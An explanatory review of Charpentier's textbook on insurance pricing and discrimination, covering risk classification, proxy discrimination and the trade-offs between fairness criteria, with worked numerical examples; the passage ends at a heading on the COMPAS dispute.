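# Arthur Charpentier's "Insurance, Biases, Discrimination and Fairness"

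## What the book is and what it asks

*Insurance, Biases, Discrimination and Fairness*, by Arthur Charpentier, is a textbook on how insurers use data to charge people different prices, and on how to define, measure and reduce unfairness in those prices. Springer published the 483-page book in May 2024 in its Springer Actuarial series. Charpentier wrote it for students, including undergraduates, and for actuaries, who estimate an insurer's future losses and calculate the prices that will cover them. He assumes only basic probability and statistics, and draws on philosophy, economics and computer science as well as actuarial mathematics.

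Charpentier is an actuary and a professor of mathematics at the Université du Québec à Montréal. He studied at ENSAE, the French school of statistics and economics, and earned his doctorate at KU Leuven in 2006. He once directed the Data Science for Actuaries programme of the French Institute of Actuaries, and he edited an earlier handbook, *Computational Actuarial Science with R*.

The book grew out of a study Charpentier wrote for the Institut Louis Bachelier, a French research network for finance and insurance, which published it in July 2022. His *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022), a shorter technical paper on some of the same questions, followed in December. While the book was in press, he was leading a research project on fair insurance pricing, which runs from 2023 to 2026 with the foundation of the reinsurer SCOR. The project's page, *Fairness of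 predictive models*, lists a successor to the book, *Risk-Priced Society: Insurance, Algorithms, and Climate in the Age of Prediction*, in open review in English and French in August 2026. The successor's subtitle adds climate, which Charpentier had already connected with discrimination in a December 2024 interview with Baker (2024), in *Actuarial ethics and the future of the profession*. Insurers know fairly precisely which areas flood and would rather not sell there. He compared this with redlining, the American practice of refusing service to whole neighbourhoods, which affected poor communities and minorities.

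### How an insurer sets a price

Insurance pools risk. Each policyholder pays a known premium in advance, the insurer takes on a loss whose date and size nobody knows, and the premiums of the many who have no losses that year cover the losses of the few who do. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, cite Chaufton's 1886 definition of insurance as compensating for the effects of chance through "mutuality organised according to the laws of statistics".

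In an invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 drivers for a year, and every accident costs €4,000. Half of the drivers have a 5% chance of an accident and the other half a 15% chance. The insurer expects 100 accidents, or €400,000 of claims. If it cannot tell the drivers apart, it has to charge everyone the average, E[Y] = €400, where Y is the yearly loss on a policy. This is the pure premium, the expected loss on a policy before expenses and profit.

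Now suppose the insurer holds some information X about each driver, such as age, type of car or past claims, and that X separates the two halves. It can then practise risk classification, which means sorting policyholders into groups, or scoring them, by expected losses in order to set prices. The pure premium becomes a function of what the insurer knows,

μ(x) = E[Y | X = x],

the average loss among people whose recorded characteristics are x. The safer drivers pay €200 and the riskier ones €600.

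The insurer still collects €400,000. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz call this the balance property. A pricing model m has it if E[m(X)] = E[Y], meaning that the predicted loss, averaged over all policyholders, equals the expected loss. Sorting customers more finely therefore redistributes premiums among them without changing the total. Charpentier told Baker that insurance is "sort of a zero sum game", in which a change that is good for one policyholder is usually bad for another. This matters throughout the rest of the book because a correction that lowers one group's premiums has to raise someone else's, unless the insurer absorbs the difference.

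The price of an actual policy is higher than the pure premium, sometimes much higher. People buy anyway because most are risk-averse. *Pure Premium*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of non-life insurance, illustrates this with a coin toss that pays €2 or nothing. A risk-averse person would always rather have €1 for certain, though the average is the same. The charge above the pure premium helps explain why even cautious people insure only part of their risk.

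Charpentier, Hu and Ratz write that expected loss, E[Y], has served as a basis for premiums for over a century, so it "would seem legitimate" to use the conditional expected loss, E[Y | X = x], too, for some appropriate risk factors X. Most of the dispute is about which risk factors are appropriate.

Economists call the ideal behind the formula actuarial fairness, meaning that each person's premium should match their expected loss. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the notion to a 1963 article by the economist Kenneth Arrow and explains the intuition that in a fair exchange, both sides get something of similar value. But it dismisses actuarial fairness as a practical test of personalised pricing. One difficulty is that nobody observes a single driver's expected loss, only the average among drivers who look alike on the recorded variables. If the insurer in the example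 adds annual mileage to its records, the €200 drivers may split into a €100 group and a €300 group. A premium that was actuarially fair last year is then too high for some and too low for others, though no one's driving has changed.

Despite its name, the principle is not clearly a moral one. Springer's description of Charpentier's book calls premiums that reflect true risk "economically and ethically motivated". In an interview with Baker seven months after publication, Charpentier said that economists introduced the term and that it is about efficiency and accuracy, not ethics. The two statements are compatible, since a practice may have an ethical motive even if its technical name doesn't describe an ethical standard. Still, the interview is the safer guide to how he uses the term.

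### Mutuality and solidarity

This literature has two competing ideas of sharing. Under mutuality, policyholders pool their losses, but each pays according to the risk he or she brings, €200 or €600 in the example. Under solidarity, everyone pays €400, whatever the risk. The terms are easy to confuse because French writers also use *mutualisation* for the broad sharing of risk among all policyholders, which is closer to solidarity.

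Mutuality still involves a lot of sharing. Among the 500 safer drivers, about 25 will have an accident and the other 475 will pay for them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* follows earlier insurance scholars in calling this chance solidarity, which means that people with the same risk share the cost of bad luck. All insurance includes it. Risk solidarity also subsidises people with higher risks. With a flat €400 premium, each safer driver gives €200 to a riskier one, €100,000 in all, before anyone has had an accident. Income solidarity subsidises people with low incomes. Private insurers usually provide only chance solidarity.

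The choice between actuarial fairness and solidarity depends partly on what people are responsible for. *Better Together?* (2021) notes that some writers defend actuarial fairness by arguing that nobody should bear costs that result from other people's actions. But actuarial pricing applies the same rule to a reckless driver and a person with an inherited illness. The main pressure to use it is commercial, because low-risk customers who pay the average price have a reason to leave. Under solidarity, on this account, the pool shares the cost of a high risk that someone did not choose, as it does with other misfortunes. Charpentier told Baker that a higher premium seems fair for someone who chooses to take up extreme sports, but he left open whether an insurer should charge more to someone with a hearing disability, who had no choice.

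*That's Not Fair* (2025), an article in the *British Journal of Sociology*, places insurance on a continuum between collective arrangements based on solidarity and individual, actuarial ones, and cites Charpentier's work among the sources for this idea. A scheme's position on the continuum shapes what its members regard as fair, and for whom.

### The word "discrimination"

Charpentier uses "discriminate" in its older, neutral sense of "distinguish", rather than its ordinary sense of treating people unfairly. He can therefore say, without accusing actuaries of unfairness, that they "are paid to discriminate", as he told Baker, so long as they do it with respect to risk. Whether a particular distinction is wrongful is a separate question.

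Lawyers use "discrimination" more narrowly. In the 2022 paper, Charpentier quotes a French legal dictionary that defines it as a differentiation contrary to civil equality, made on criteria that the law forbids. The dictionary also lists the neutral sense, but as rare. He also points to a deeper mismatch between law and insurance. The law gives each individual a right to equal treatment and does not let anyone suffer for belonging to a group, especially one they did not choose to join, whereas insurers reason from group averages and aim at a kind of equality within each group. If a woman pays the correct average price for women, the insurer considers that fair, but it may be unlawful.

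A sensitive attribute, which Charpentier writes as S, is a characteristic such as sex or race on the basis of which treating people differently is prohibited or contested. For most of the book he takes S to be a single attribute. In the 2022 paper it has two values, and he labels the groups "favoured" (S = 0) and "disadvantaged" (S = 1). These labels refer only to risk. The disadvantaged group is the one in which the insured event is more likely, P[Y = 1 | S = 1] > P[Y = 1 | S = 0], and the notation does not require that one group hold power over the other.

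Much of the trouble comes from proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about a sensitive attribute. Charpentier takes one example from New York taxi records. In 2015 Noah Deneau wondered whether anonymised trip data could reveal which drivers were devout Muslims. The records had no column for religion, so he looked for drivers who were regularly inactive during the daily prayer periods, and found four who might fit the pattern. Nobody checked the four guesses, so the example proves little about accuracy. But it shows how ordinary a proxy can look, and why deleting the sensitive attribute S from a pricing model does not remove the information S carries.

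### Twelve chapters in four parts

The book has an introduction followed by eleven chapters in four parts. The first part, on insurance and predictive modelling, starts with the basics of actuarial pricing and surveys the models that insurers fit to data. It ends with a long chapter on interpretability, accuracy and calibration. A model is well calibrated if events that it predicts with 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Readers need this material because later chapters define fairness criteria in terms of a model's predictions and the outcomes that follow.

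The second part is about data. One chapter covers the kinds of data that insurers hold, another collects examples of discrimination, and a third discusses the difference between observations and experiments. Insurers mostly work with observations, which make it hard to tell whether a characteristic causes losses or is only correlated with them.

The third part contains the formal definitions of fairness, with one chapter on group fairness (whether and how predictions differ between groups) and one on individual fairness (whether the model treats comparable people alike). The fourth part is about mitigation, meaning changes that reduce a model's measured unfairness. Its chapters cover, in order, pre-processing, which alters the data before training; in-processing, which alters the training itself; and post-processing, which adjusts the predictions afterwards.

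The book has "fairness" in its title, so it is a little surprising that the first fairness chapter begins on page 309 of a main text that ends on page 433. The practical methods are in the three mitigation chapters, which also come late and take up only 49 pages in total.

Readers can rerun the book's methods in the statistical language R with Charpentier's companion *InsurFair R package*. It includes an artificial data set (toydata2), a motor insurance data set (frenchmotor), and functions that compute fairness measures. In one worked example, he fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the motor data with the driver's sex among the predictors. He then plots the scores of men and women separately, checks the calibration of each group, and draws the mapping from one group's scores to the other's. This mapping leads towards the post-processing methods in the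 final part.

### The questions and the main claims

The 2022 study began with a worry about the effects of more individualized pricing. In *Insurance*, his presentation of the study for the Institut Louis Bachelier, Beacco asked what happens to the insurance business if individual pricing keeps growing at the expense of shared risk, and whether insurers can sort their customers without using discriminatory criteria. He also asked which biases the people who build algorithms can avoid, and what equity, a notion both abstract and deeply rooted in society, should mean in a price.

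In his introduction, Charpentier calls discrimination in insurance "fundamentally an ill-defined, unsolvable problem", but says he will try to connect the legal, philosophical and economic approaches to it. "Ill-defined" is easy to defend because "discrimination" has so many meanings. "Unsolvable" is a stronger claim, because once a legislator has fixed which attributes insurers may not use and which criterion a price must meet, much of what remains is calculation, which Charpentier spends a large part of the book teaching. But calculation cannot determine which criterion to choose when the premium that satisfies one reasonable demand violates another.

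He keeps returning to this conflict in his later work. In November 2025 the Institut Louis Bachelier's *New publication of the PARI Chair* announced a working paper by Charpentier, Olivier Côté and Marie-Pier Côté that treats actuarial fairness, solidarity and causation as three complementary pillars of fair pricing. By September 2026 the SCOR Foundation was listing a paper of his whose title calls a very similar trio a "trilemma".

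A second claim is that a model may be neither good nor bad in itself but is never neutral. The phrasing echoes the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg, whom Charpentier quotes in the 2022 paper. An insurance pricing model formalizes a picture of the world, and that picture comes from data that may be biased. Letting a machine choose the variables does not help by itself. Barry and Charpentier (2023) point out that automation can remove an actuary's subjective judgment and leave the biases in place, and that even an unbiased model need not be fair. The problem is also not new. Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, find that some algorithmic biases are older ones in a renewed form, while others reverse the earlier order.

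This leads to the distinction that organises the book, between faults in the data and faults in the model. In the introduction, Charpentier cites Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who remark that auditing algorithms is necessary but that people find it boring compared with protecting humanity from superintelligent machines. Audits often look for mundane faults, such as one Charpentier described to Baker, in which an insurer raises a customer's premium because satellite images appear to show a swimming pool in the garden, when the customer has no pool. The model may price pools correctly, but a better model fitted to the same images would repeat the mistake. The record has to be corrected, and Charpentier added that customers usually have no way to do this. A model fault occurs, for example, when the records are accurate but the model is too rigid to capture a small group's losses. Members of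 that group will pay the wrong price until someone changes the model.

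## The case for pricing by risk, and how bias enters

An insurer that charges everyone the same price needs its safest customers to stay. In the earlier example, 1,000 drivers each pay €400 a year, though half have an expected annual loss of €200 and half €600. A rival that can tell the two groups apart offers the safer drivers a policy at €250. If all 500 switch, the first insurer is left with 500 riskier drivers, who pay €200,000 in premiums and are expected to claim €300,000. It must raise its price to €600 or lose €100,000 a year. If only half of the safer drivers switch, the break-even price rises to about €467, which gives the other half more reason to leave.

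Actuaries call this adverse selection. Steiner (2018) also describes how low-risk customers leave and their former insurer must raise its premiums or accept a loss. Barry and Charpentier explain that a single rate would be enough without competition, but once one company segments its customers, the others lose money until they do the same.

Risk-based prices also avoid hidden subsidies. Under the flat premium, nobody has checked whether the riskier drivers who receive the €200 subsidy are poorer or merely more reckless. Risk-based prices can reward prevention too. Telematics devices record a car's speed, position and acceleration, so a careful driver can earn a discount. This only works for things people can change, which excludes their age. Even then, Charpentier warned Baker, customers who know what the insurer measures will try to improve those measurements, which may or may not make them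 safer.

Adverse selection is not always harmful, however. The University of Kent's *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* argues that limiting insurers' use of personal data can lead to more risk being insured, provided that not too many low-risk customers leave. Suppose cover is voluntary, and half of each group buys it when safer drivers pay €200 and riskier drivers pay €600. The insurer then covers €200,000 of expected losses. At a flat €511, perhaps only 100 safer drivers buy, but 350 riskier ones do. The insurer then has 450 customers instead of 500, but covers €230,000 of expected losses. If all the safer drivers left, the price would return to €600 and the covered losses would fall to €150,000. The outcome depends on how strongly each group reacts to price, which varies from market to market.

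### Statistical discrimination

Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging a person by the average of his or her group because the average is informative. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory in the early 1970s. Phelps suggested that what people call racism could result from "the impersonal pursuit of maximum profit", without any hostility. For instance, an employer who cannot observe an applicant's productivity may rely on his beliefs about the applicant's group.

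Charpentier writes that this is more or less what actuaries mean by fair classification. He also quotes Gary Becker, who defended profiling by the police and airport security where it works, but conceded that it is "unfair" to the many innocent people it singles out. Becker proposed testing profiling by recording how often searches of each group find something. An insurer can run a similar test by comparing each group's premiums with its later claims. A surcharge for Scorpios would fail this test. One for young drivers would probably pass, but that would show only that the premium is right for the group on average.

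### What a group average leaves out

An average can be right and still say little about one person. Barry and Charpentier split the variance of a policyholder's yearly loss Y into two parts, using Θ for whatever would fully describe that person's risk:

Var[Y] = E[Var[Y | Θ]] + Var[E[Y | Θ]].

The last term is the variation between people's expected losses, which a perfect classification would pass on to policyholders through their premiums. The other term is the variation due to luck, which the insurer bears. For the 1,000 drivers, the total variance is 1,440,000 squared euros, and the difference between the two halves accounts for 40,000 of it, under 3%. The riskier drivers pay three times as much as the safer ones, although 85% of the riskier group will have no accident this year.

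The US Supreme Court took up this objection in *Norris* (1983), a case about a retirement plan that paid women less per month because women live longer on average. The Court held that even "a true generalization" about a class cannot justify treating people by class. Avraham (2021), who quotes the decision, observes that insurance is unusual because statistical discrimination by definition involves no malice but still raises serious moral and legal problems. Taken literally, the Court's sentence would rule out nearly all insurance pricing, since a discount for careful drivers is also a generalization about a class. Critics therefore need another reason to object to pricing by sex but not to pricing by speeding.

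Many of them appeal to the principle that nobody should be worse off because of something that does not reflect their own choices. Charpentier's contrast between extreme sports and a hearing disability fits this principle, but he told Baker that the frontier is "very difficult to assess", and other cases are less clear. Some people say that living on a flood plain is a choice, while others point out that poorer households may be unable to afford anywhere else. Even smoking was once in dispute. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a genetic disposition might cause both the habit and lung cancer. He was wrong about the cancer, but if he had been right, a surcharge for smokers would have charged them for their genes.

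The more recent essay *Qui doit partager le risque avec qui ?* ("Who should share risk with whom?"; Charpentier, 2026) shifts the question from the price to who is in the pool. Insurers have to decide who belongs to the group that shares losses, and then how to divide the cost within it. A change in the pricing rule can leave the group as it is, but it can also reshape the group if it pushes some people out or leads the insurer to refuse them. When we argue about the right price, we can therefore overlook the question of whom we are still willing to insure together.

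A ban on price differences can fail if insurers may still refuse customers. Massachusetts banned racial differences in life insurance premiums in 1884. Frederick Hoffman replied in 1896, in a book that Prudential supported, that Black Americans had higher mortality, so charging them the same as white customers would be statistically inequitable. He proposed not insuring them at all. According to Barry and Charpentier, Hoffman's argument kept to the letter of the law and made Black Americans uninsurable.

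### Sex in European insurance

The European Union bars insurers from charging men and women different premiums, even if actuarial data support the difference. In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had allowed such pricing. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had compared sex to race because the insured person "has no influence" over either. She also argued that life expectancy depends heavily on work, diet and other habits, for which sex is a crude substitute.

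Women still live longer than men on average, but according to Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, EU rules forbid pricing on sex either directly or indirectly. An insurer can easily stop direct use by deleting sex from the data, but indirect use is much harder to stop.

### Leaving the sensitive attribute out

Fairness through unawareness means leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model and doing nothing else. Charpentier's blog post *Paradoxes of segmentation and discrimination in insurance* (2025) begins with the usual defence of this approach, which is that a decision cannot be racist if whoever made it had no information about ethnic origin.

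The book's first simulated example shows what is wrong with this defence, and also what is right with it. Charpentier generates 600 training cases in which a hidden factor influences three things: a recorded variable x, membership of group A or B, and whether the person makes a claim. Group membership has no effect of its own on claims. He then fits a logistic regression using x alone, which gives the score

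m(x) = exp(−0.139 + 1.134x) / (1 + exp(−0.139 + 1.134x)).

The predicted claim probability is about 22% for a person with x = −1 and about 73% for one with x = +1. Each extra unit of x roughly triples the odds. Two people with the same x get the same score, whichever group they belong to. But the average score is about 65% in group A and 25% in group B, because the hidden factor makes both high values of x and membership of group A more likely.

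One can call this model fair, since it treats people with the same record identically and group A does make more claims. One can also call it unfair, because if premiums follow the scores, members of group A pay more than two and a half times as much on average, even though belonging to that group doesn't cause claims. The model also fails demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions in both groups. Most people would accept the gap if the hidden factor is a taste for fast driving, but they might not if it is poverty.

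If x is only a rough measure of the hidden factor, group membership carries some of the missing information, and people in group A will claim more often than people in group B with the same x. Adding group membership to the model would then improve its predictions, even though group membership doesn't cause claims.

The same thing happens with real drivers. In *Discrimination by proxy (a real case study)*, a post on his blog Freakonometrics, Charpentier ranks the variables in a French motor portfolio by importance and adds them one at a time to a model of claims that never includes sex. With no variables, the average prediction is the same for men and women. With 15, it is almost 9% for men and 8.2% for women, which reproduces the gap in the original data. He then tries to predict each driver's sex from the same 15 variables and can't. So an insurer can't rule out discrimination by proxy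 by showing that its variables don't predict a driver's sex, because variables that reveal little about any one driver can still produce a clear difference between the averages for men and women.

The arithmetic behind this is short. A price based only on permitted variables is a weighted average of the expected losses in each group:

μ(x) = Σₛ E[Y | X = x, S = s] · P[S = s | X = x].

A model that omits sex can still price by it, because its price for each car averages men's and women's expected losses, weighted by their shares of that car's drivers. Suppose that men have an expected loss of €500 and women €300, whichever of two cars they drive, and that men are 80% of the first car's drivers but only 20% of the second's. The model charges €460 for the first car and €340 for the second. Neither car is more dangerous, so the €120 difference comes entirely from who drives them. Lindholm, Richman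 and colleagues, in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, describe this as implicit learning of a protected characteristic from other variables. Their discrimination-free price removes it by using the same male and female weights for both cars.

In *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025), Charpentier, Olivier Côté and Marie-Pier Côté measure how strongly the permitted variables act as proxies for a missing attribute for each policyholder. Their measure, proxy vulnerability, is the difference between the premium from a model that omits the attribute and an "aware" premium that takes it into account. They apply their method to data on about 768,000 vehicles and divide the policyholders into segments to find where unfair discrimination is most severe.

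### How bias gets into the data

Insurers may also rely more on proxies after a ban. *Gender Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) uses insurers' filings to compare their pricing formulas before and after a ban on pricing by gender. People with the characteristics of young men, the riskiest group, paid up to 10% more on average. The risk scores for car types associated with young men rose by up to 20%, which also raises the price for young women who drive those cars.

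Omitted variables can mislead an insurer even when every record is correct. In 1980s US lawsuits against pricing by gender, plaintiffs argued that women's claims cost less because women drove less, and that insurers should price by mileage instead. An invented portfolio shows how much omitting a variable could matter.

| Yearly mileage | Men: accidents / drivers | Women: accidents / drivers |
|---|---|---|
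| Low | 8 / 200 (4%) | 40 / 800 (5%) |
| High | 96 / 800 (12%) | 26 / 200 (13%) |
| All | 104 / 1,000 (10.4%) | 66 / 1,000 (6.6%) |

An insurer that knows only drivers' sex will charge men more, but one that also knows mileage will charge women slightly more than men at each mileage level. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens here because most of the men drive a lot and most of the women don't. Adding mileage doesn't prove that it is the true cause, because another variable could reverse the result again. Barry and Charpentier are sceptical of the search for "true" risk factors, because causes are hard to establish and people tend to accept the ones that suit their time.

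Claims data also have a selection problem, since they record the claims people file and not the accidents they have. American insurers found that customers with poor credit scores cost more, and told regulators that a good score reflects careful behaviour. Public representatives countered that the scores predicted who would file a claim after an accident, not who would have an accident. A driver without savings may have to claim for a dented door that a driver with savings could pay to fix. Both sides agreed that the scores predicted losses, but they disagreed about whether people should pay more for being poor.

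The way records are used can also change what gets recorded. When US health reform began to penalise hospitals that readmitted too many patients within 30 days, some hospitals recorded readmissions under another code. A health insurer that trains a model on those records will find a drop in readmissions that comes only from the change in coding.

Finally, someone had to decide which categories to record. In the 1970s, American training manuals for underwriters, the staff who decide whom to insure, still described women as unreliable, unstable in their jobs and incapable of making financial decisions. Such ideas helped justify sex as a standard rating category, but an actuary who finds a column for sex in the data years later may treat it as a neutral fact.

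### Why redlining is hard to untangle

A customer's address helps to predict traffic, theft and repair costs, and in a segregated city it also predicts race. Barry and Charpentier write that once American law forbade the use of race, insurers and lenders began to define areas by who lived in them. A federal survey in the 1960s found that many institutions refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods, and that the refusals had made services and infrastructure there worse. An actuary who later measures higher losses in such a neighbourhood may be correct, but some of the risk may exist because insurers once refused to serve it, and current claims data alone cannot show how much.

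Car insurance premiums still differ between neighbourhoods. Barry and Charpentier cite a 2017 analysis of large US insurers that found average car liability premiums 10% higher in ZIP codes associated with minorities. Hardy (2023), in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, reports that premiums in Milwaukee are about 50–100% higher in mainly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Population density does not seem to explain the difference. Wisconsin requires drivers to have liability insurance, so residents who need a car for work can't avoid the cost.

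A gap in premiums does not by itself prove discrimination, because expected claims may also differ. To find out, an analyst would have to compare people of different races within the same area and risk class, which requires data on race. Some researchers therefore want insurers to collect protected attributes and use them to monitor prices. Dropping the address would remove a proxy for race, but also information about traffic and theft.

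### What machine learning changes

Barry and Charpentier sort the older complaints about insurance classification into three kinds. Some classes rest on prejudice and do not reflect risk. Others correlate with risk but do not cause it, as would be true of sex if mileage were the real cause. Others use a variable that causes losses, but society has decided that everyone should share those losses, as most countries have done with genetic data in health insurance.

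Prejudice persists after automation because the data already contain social stereotypes. The data also cover some people poorly, such as those who work informally or are rarely online. The main change is that a modern data set can leave people out unintentionally, whereas Hoffman selected his populations to prove a point.

Critics used to blame actuaries for the causal stories they told about their customers. Now they worry that nobody can explain the correlations models use, for example when a model predicts car accidents from satellite images of drivers' homes. A medical case from the 1990s shows the danger of relying on correlation alone. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk, and it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals knew that these patients were in particular danger and treated them faster, so more of them survived.

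Bans on particular variables have probably lost the most effectiveness. Deleting a variable usually worked when a tariff had a handful of factors, but a model with hundreds of inputs can reconstruct much of what the regulator removed. Legal scholars have suggested that an algorithm without genetic test results might use television habits instead. In his 2022 study, Charpentier wrote that removing a sensitive variable is likely to amplify discrimination. In his French motor data, however, the model without sex reproduced the original gap and did not widen it.

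Barry and Charpentier point out that men and women will still pay different prices on average if an insurer ignores sex. The insurer can use sex to equalise the averages, but then a man and a woman with otherwise identical records will pay different prices.

Much of this was a forecast. Barry and Charpentier acknowledged in 2022 that pricing models had not changed significantly in practice, and that they were analysing what the new techniques made possible. Their more original worry is political, that personal scores could make it harder for people to contest unfair pricing together. *Melting contestation* (Barry and Charpentier, 2023) argues that mathematical fairness criteria start from a list of protected groups, but those groups won protection through public argument and lawsuits. Anyone could read an old pricing table and object to a line in it, whereas a customer who receives an explanation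 of a personal score learns about one case and may never find out that thousands of similar people have the same grievance. France's financial supervisor also thinks the subject is too important to leave to modellers, and wants financial institutions to set explicit fairness objectives and document their choices at every level of decision-making (ACPR, 2026).

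## Measuring fairness between groups and between individuals

To set a fairness objective, an insurer needs a definition it can check against its prices. Charpentier's 2022 paper tabulates thirteen definitions that compare groups, most of them variants of three. All three relate the sensitive attribute S to the outcome Y (whether someone claims, or how much) and to the model's prediction Ŷ. In a yes-or-no problem, the model computes a score m(X) and predicts a claim if the score exceeds a threshold. In pricing, the prediction is the premium. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

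- Demographic parity, Ŷ ⊥ S: predictions have the same distribution in every group.
- Equalized odds, Ŷ ⊥ S | Y: predictions do not depend on the group among people with the same actual outcome.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ S | m(X): outcomes do not depend on the group among people with the same score. (The 2022 paper misprints this as Y ⊥ m(X) | S, which would mean that the score predicts nothing within either group.)

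In the earlier example of 1,000 drivers, half have an expected loss of €200 and half have an expected loss of €600. Suppose the safer half includes 400 of the 500 women but only 100 of the 500 men.

| | Risk-based: women | Risk-based: men | Flat: women | Flat: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average premium | €280 | €520 | €400 | €400 |
| Average premium of drivers with no accident | €273 | €513 | €400 | €400 |
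| Expected loss of those who pay €200 | €200 | €200 | – | – |
| Expected loss of those who pay €400 | – | – | €280 | €520 |
| Expected loss of those who pay €600 | €600 | €600 | – | – |

Risk-based premiums satisfy sufficiency but fail the other two criteria. The flat premium satisfies those two but fails sufficiency, because women pay €400 for cover worth €280 while men pay €400 for cover worth €520. Choosing between the criteria therefore involves the same choice insurers have long faced between actuarial fairness and solidarity.

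When the prediction is an amount of money, demographic parity has a weak and a strong form. The weak form requires only equal averages, E[Ŷ | S = 0] = E[Ŷ | S = 1]. The strong form requires the same share of each group to pay less than any given amount. If an insurer charges every man €400, half of the women €200 and the other half €600, the averages are equal, but the strong form fails because half of the women pay more than any man.

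### Which criterion suits an insurer

Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, argue that private insurers should measure fairness by sufficiency, which requires that customers who pay the same premium have the same expected claims, regardless of group. If men and women both pay $800 a year but the men's expected claims are twice as high, the men get twice as much cover for their money. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who sells men twice as much bread as women for the same price.

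They reject equalized odds because it compares people by what happened to them. Under chance solidarity, equally risky people share the cost of bad luck, so this year's accident can't justify a difference in this year's premium. In the table, accident-free men pay far more on average than accident-free women, even though everyone pays exactly their expected loss. A year without an accident is weak evidence of low risk, and most accident-free men are still riskier drivers.

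Baumann and Loi object to demographic parity because it makes an insurer treat people with the same risk differently, unless the insurer charges everyone the same. Suppose that 80% of women and 20% of men are safer drivers, and that all safer drivers pay p and all riskier drivers pay q. The average premium is then 0.8p + 0.2q for women and 0.2p + 0.8q for men, and these are equal only if p = q. But a flat price drives away safe customers in a competitive market, so Baumann and Loi think it requires the state to make insurance compulsory.

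The argument assumes, as they state openly, that private insurance involves only chance solidarity. Anyone who thinks drivers should also share the cost of high risk can reject this premise. Sufficiency is also a weak safeguard by itself. An insurer that used no information except sex could charge every woman €280 and every man €520. No man and woman would pay the same premium, so there would be nobody to compare and the insurer would pass the test, even though EU law forbids this kind of pricing. Sufficiency therefore needs a separate rule about which variables an insurer may use.

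Calibration within groups is stricter, because the expected loss must also equal the premium: E[Y | m(X) = μ, S = s] = μ. *Balance and fairness through multicalibration in nonlife insurance pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) combines calibration and fairness in this way and tests the method on motor insurance data. Pricing by sex alone would also satisfy calibration within groups. Apart from fairness, insurers have a commercial reason to want calibration, since it means that premiums cover claims at every price level.

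### Twenty-four people

Charpentier compares the criteria on an artificial data set of 24 people. The model applies the same threshold to everyone and flags those who score above it as likely to suffer some bad event, such as an accident.

| | Group 1 (8 people) | Group 2 (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, event happened (true positives) | 2 | 8 |
| Flagged, no event (false positives) | 0 | 4 |
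| Not flagged, event happened (false negatives) | 3 | 1 |
| Not flagged, no event (true negatives) | 3 | 3 |
| Share flagged | 2/8 = 25% | 12/16 = 75% |
| True positive rate | 2/5 = 40% | 8/9 = 88.9% |
| False positive rate | 0/3 = 0% | 4/7 = 57.1% |
| Precision | 2/2 = 100% | 8/12 = 66.7% |

The model fails all three criteria. It flags a different share of each group, which violates demographic parity, and its true and false positive rates differ between the groups, which violates equalized odds. Sufficiency requires both groups to have the same precision, which is the share of flagged people who have the event, and the same share of unflagged people who don't have it. The model violates sufficiency because 50% of unflagged people in group 1 had no event, compared with 75% in group 2.

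Charpentier calls group 1 the favoured group because its scores are lower. Yet the event happened to 5 of its 8 members (62.5%), compared with 9 of the 16 in group 2 (56.3%). An insurer that raised premiums for flagged people would therefore put most of the increase on group 2, which had the lower rate of losses.

Moving the common threshold doesn't help much. The most accurate one makes seven errors instead of eight, but it flags nobody in group 1. With separate thresholds, the model can flag 50% of each group, but then two people with the same score may get different decisions because of their group.

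### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose 10% of policyholders in one group file a claim and 20% in another do. If scores are calibrated in each group, the average score in each group equals its claim rate. The averages are then 10% and 20%, so demographic parity fails.

Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict when claim rates differ between groups, unless the predictions are unrelated to the outcome. Charpentier illustrates this exception with two groups of 100 people, where the event happens to 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second. In each group, the model flags half of the people who have the event and half of those who don't, so it satisfies both criteria but is no better than a coin toss. Its precision is still 60% in the first group and 40% in the second.

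In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general result about three fairness conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, people who have the event should get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have the event should also get the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same rate of events.

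A few lines of algebra show why. Call the average score a among people who claim and b among people who don't, with the same a and b in both groups. In a group with claim rate p, calibration requires

pa + (1 − p)b = p, so b = (1 − a) · p / (1 − p).

With claim rates of 10% and 20%, b must equal both (1 − a)/9 and (1 − a)/4. That is possible only if a = 1 and b = 0, which means that everyone who claims had a score of 100% and everyone else had 0. No insurer can predict accidents that accurately. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the claim rates are nearly equal.

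For yes-or-no predictions, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the conflict from one formula:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) · (1 − precision) / precision · true positive rate.

If a model has 50% precision and catches 60% of claimants in both groups, its false positive rate is 6.7% in a group with a 10% claim rate and 15% in a group with a 20% claim rate. When claim rates differ, a model with the same precision in both groups that catches the same share of claimants in each can't have equal false positive rates unless it produces no false positives. This conflict arises even when the groups are the same size. Charpentier's 2022 paper wrongly suggests that it comes from unequal group sizes, because the paper uses each group's share of the population in place of its claim rate.

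### The COMPAS dispute

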